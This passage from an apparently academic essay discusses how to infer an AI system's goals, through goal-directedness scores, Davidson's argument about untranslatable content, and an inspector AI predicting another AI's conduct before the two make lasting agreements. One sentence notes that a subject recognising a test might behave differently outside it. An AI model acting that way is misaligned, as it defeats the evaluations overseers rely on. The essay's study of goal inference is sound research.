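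The score also depends on which variables the reader considers. The mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score if the variable is its own direction of movement, and so does any system that never varies its response, if the variable is that response. If the reader leaves out the variable that matters, the score may be misleadingly low. Two readers who pick the same variables and the same possible goals will agree on the score, so this measure depends less on the reader than Orseau and colleagues' does. But it doesn't determine which variables to pick, and readers can pick only variables they themselves represent.

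The best-fitting goal may not be the one that shaped the system. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal agents in a small grid world where the reward covered between one and four squares. The agents headed for the nearest rewarded square. As the rewarded area grew, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching the area became easier and so gave less evidence that the agents were trying to reach it. A narrower goal, covering only the squares the agents went to, fitted better.

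They also prove that if a system's actions can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier state, the system scores at least as high for the earlier state as for the outcome. By this measure, an AI that could get computers only by first accumulating money would seem at least as interested in the money as in the computers. An AI that wanted only money would look much the same until it could afford the computers.

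Finally, the score describes behaviour only in the situations the system has been in. A goal that is merely correlated with the system's true goal can predict behaviour equally well in those situations, even if the two goals would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might show which variables its goal concerns, and that this approach might hold up better in new situations. The Sokoban work is a small example of the approach, although people had to supply the interpretation.

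### Whether an untranslatable goal could be recognised

On these accounts, a goal is something a description can capture. The argument for skipping human concepts allows for goals that no human description could capture, and philosophers have disagreed about whether the idea of such goals makes sense.

Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we can't make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into ours. To recognise noises as speech, we have to interpret them by finding meanings that make the speaker mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable. If every attempt failed, we would have no grounds for calling the noises a language. By the same argument, an inspector who could translate nothing about a network would have no reason to think it had a goal.

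In "AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics", Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever find it highly plausible that sophisticated AI systems have alien contents, meaning contents that people don't or can't express. An AI's states may get their meaning in a very different way from human thoughts, so their meanings may not match ours.

The Sokoban network suggests how Davidson and Cappelen and Dever could both be right. The researchers recognised it as a planner because they could translate most of its memory, and this gave them a reason to suppose that some of the 21 unlabelled channels also do something. Similarly, people know that image classifiers use patterns nobody can see because they can measure the effect on classes such as "dog". In both cases, people can recognise the untranslated part only because it affects parts they can translate. Davidson's argument is strongest against a system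 that is entirely alien, while Cappelen and Dever need only some alien contents among familiar ones.

Davidson's argument allows the interpreter to be non-human. A machine that shared more of the subject model's concepts might recognise a goal that people couldn't. People would then have only indirect evidence of the goal, such as the machine's record of correctly predicting the subject's choices.

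### Predicting conduct without naming a goal

An inspector deciding whether to trust another AI may need to know only what the AI will do, not what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits what an inspector can learn about an AI's wants, but it doesn't stop the inspector from predicting the AI's actions. Their inspector knows the complete policy before it starts looking for a reward, so it can already predict every action, and all the compatible planner-reward pairs agree with those predictions.

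A real inspector starts with the weights rather than the policy, and can use them to work out the policy one situation at a time, for situations it can construct. An agreement between two AIs will eventually reach a situation that neither has seen, and a preference for simplicity is more useful there. Suppose the apple has always been on the left. "Take the apple" and "take whatever is on the left" both fit the behavior so far, but they lead to different predictions once somebody moves the apple. Choosing between them is ordinary scientific inference, and the inspector can check whether it chose well.

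A fair test would need situations new to both the subject model and the inspector, so that the subject could not have learned a special response to them and the inspector could not have looked up the answers. A third party would build the situations, and the inspector would give a probability for each possible action before the subject acted. An inspector that wrote down a goal in English could be compared with one that used the network's own features without naming them. Both would have to beat a predictor that used only the subject's past behaviour. A subject that recognised the situations as a test might still behave differently outside it.

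Knowing how an AI system behaves can't entirely replace knowing its goals, because systems change. Suppose a system never takes an apple that is behind it. It might want all apples and fail to look behind, or it might want only the ones in front. Both possibilities predict the same choices until an engineer improves the system's search. After that, the system would start turning round only if it wants all apples. An AI that makes a lasting agreement with another has to consider such upgrades, but it can't tell from the other's present policy how they would change its behaviour. The other's internal workings might reveal this, if an inspector can tell whether the search leaves out the space behind or covers it and gives the apples there no value.

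The inspector could also improve a copy of the system and watch what it does. Taufeeque and colleagues did something like this with their Sokoban network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend its paths, which let it hold longer plans and solve a 40-by-40 level. With its planning improved, the network still pushed the boxes onto the targets.
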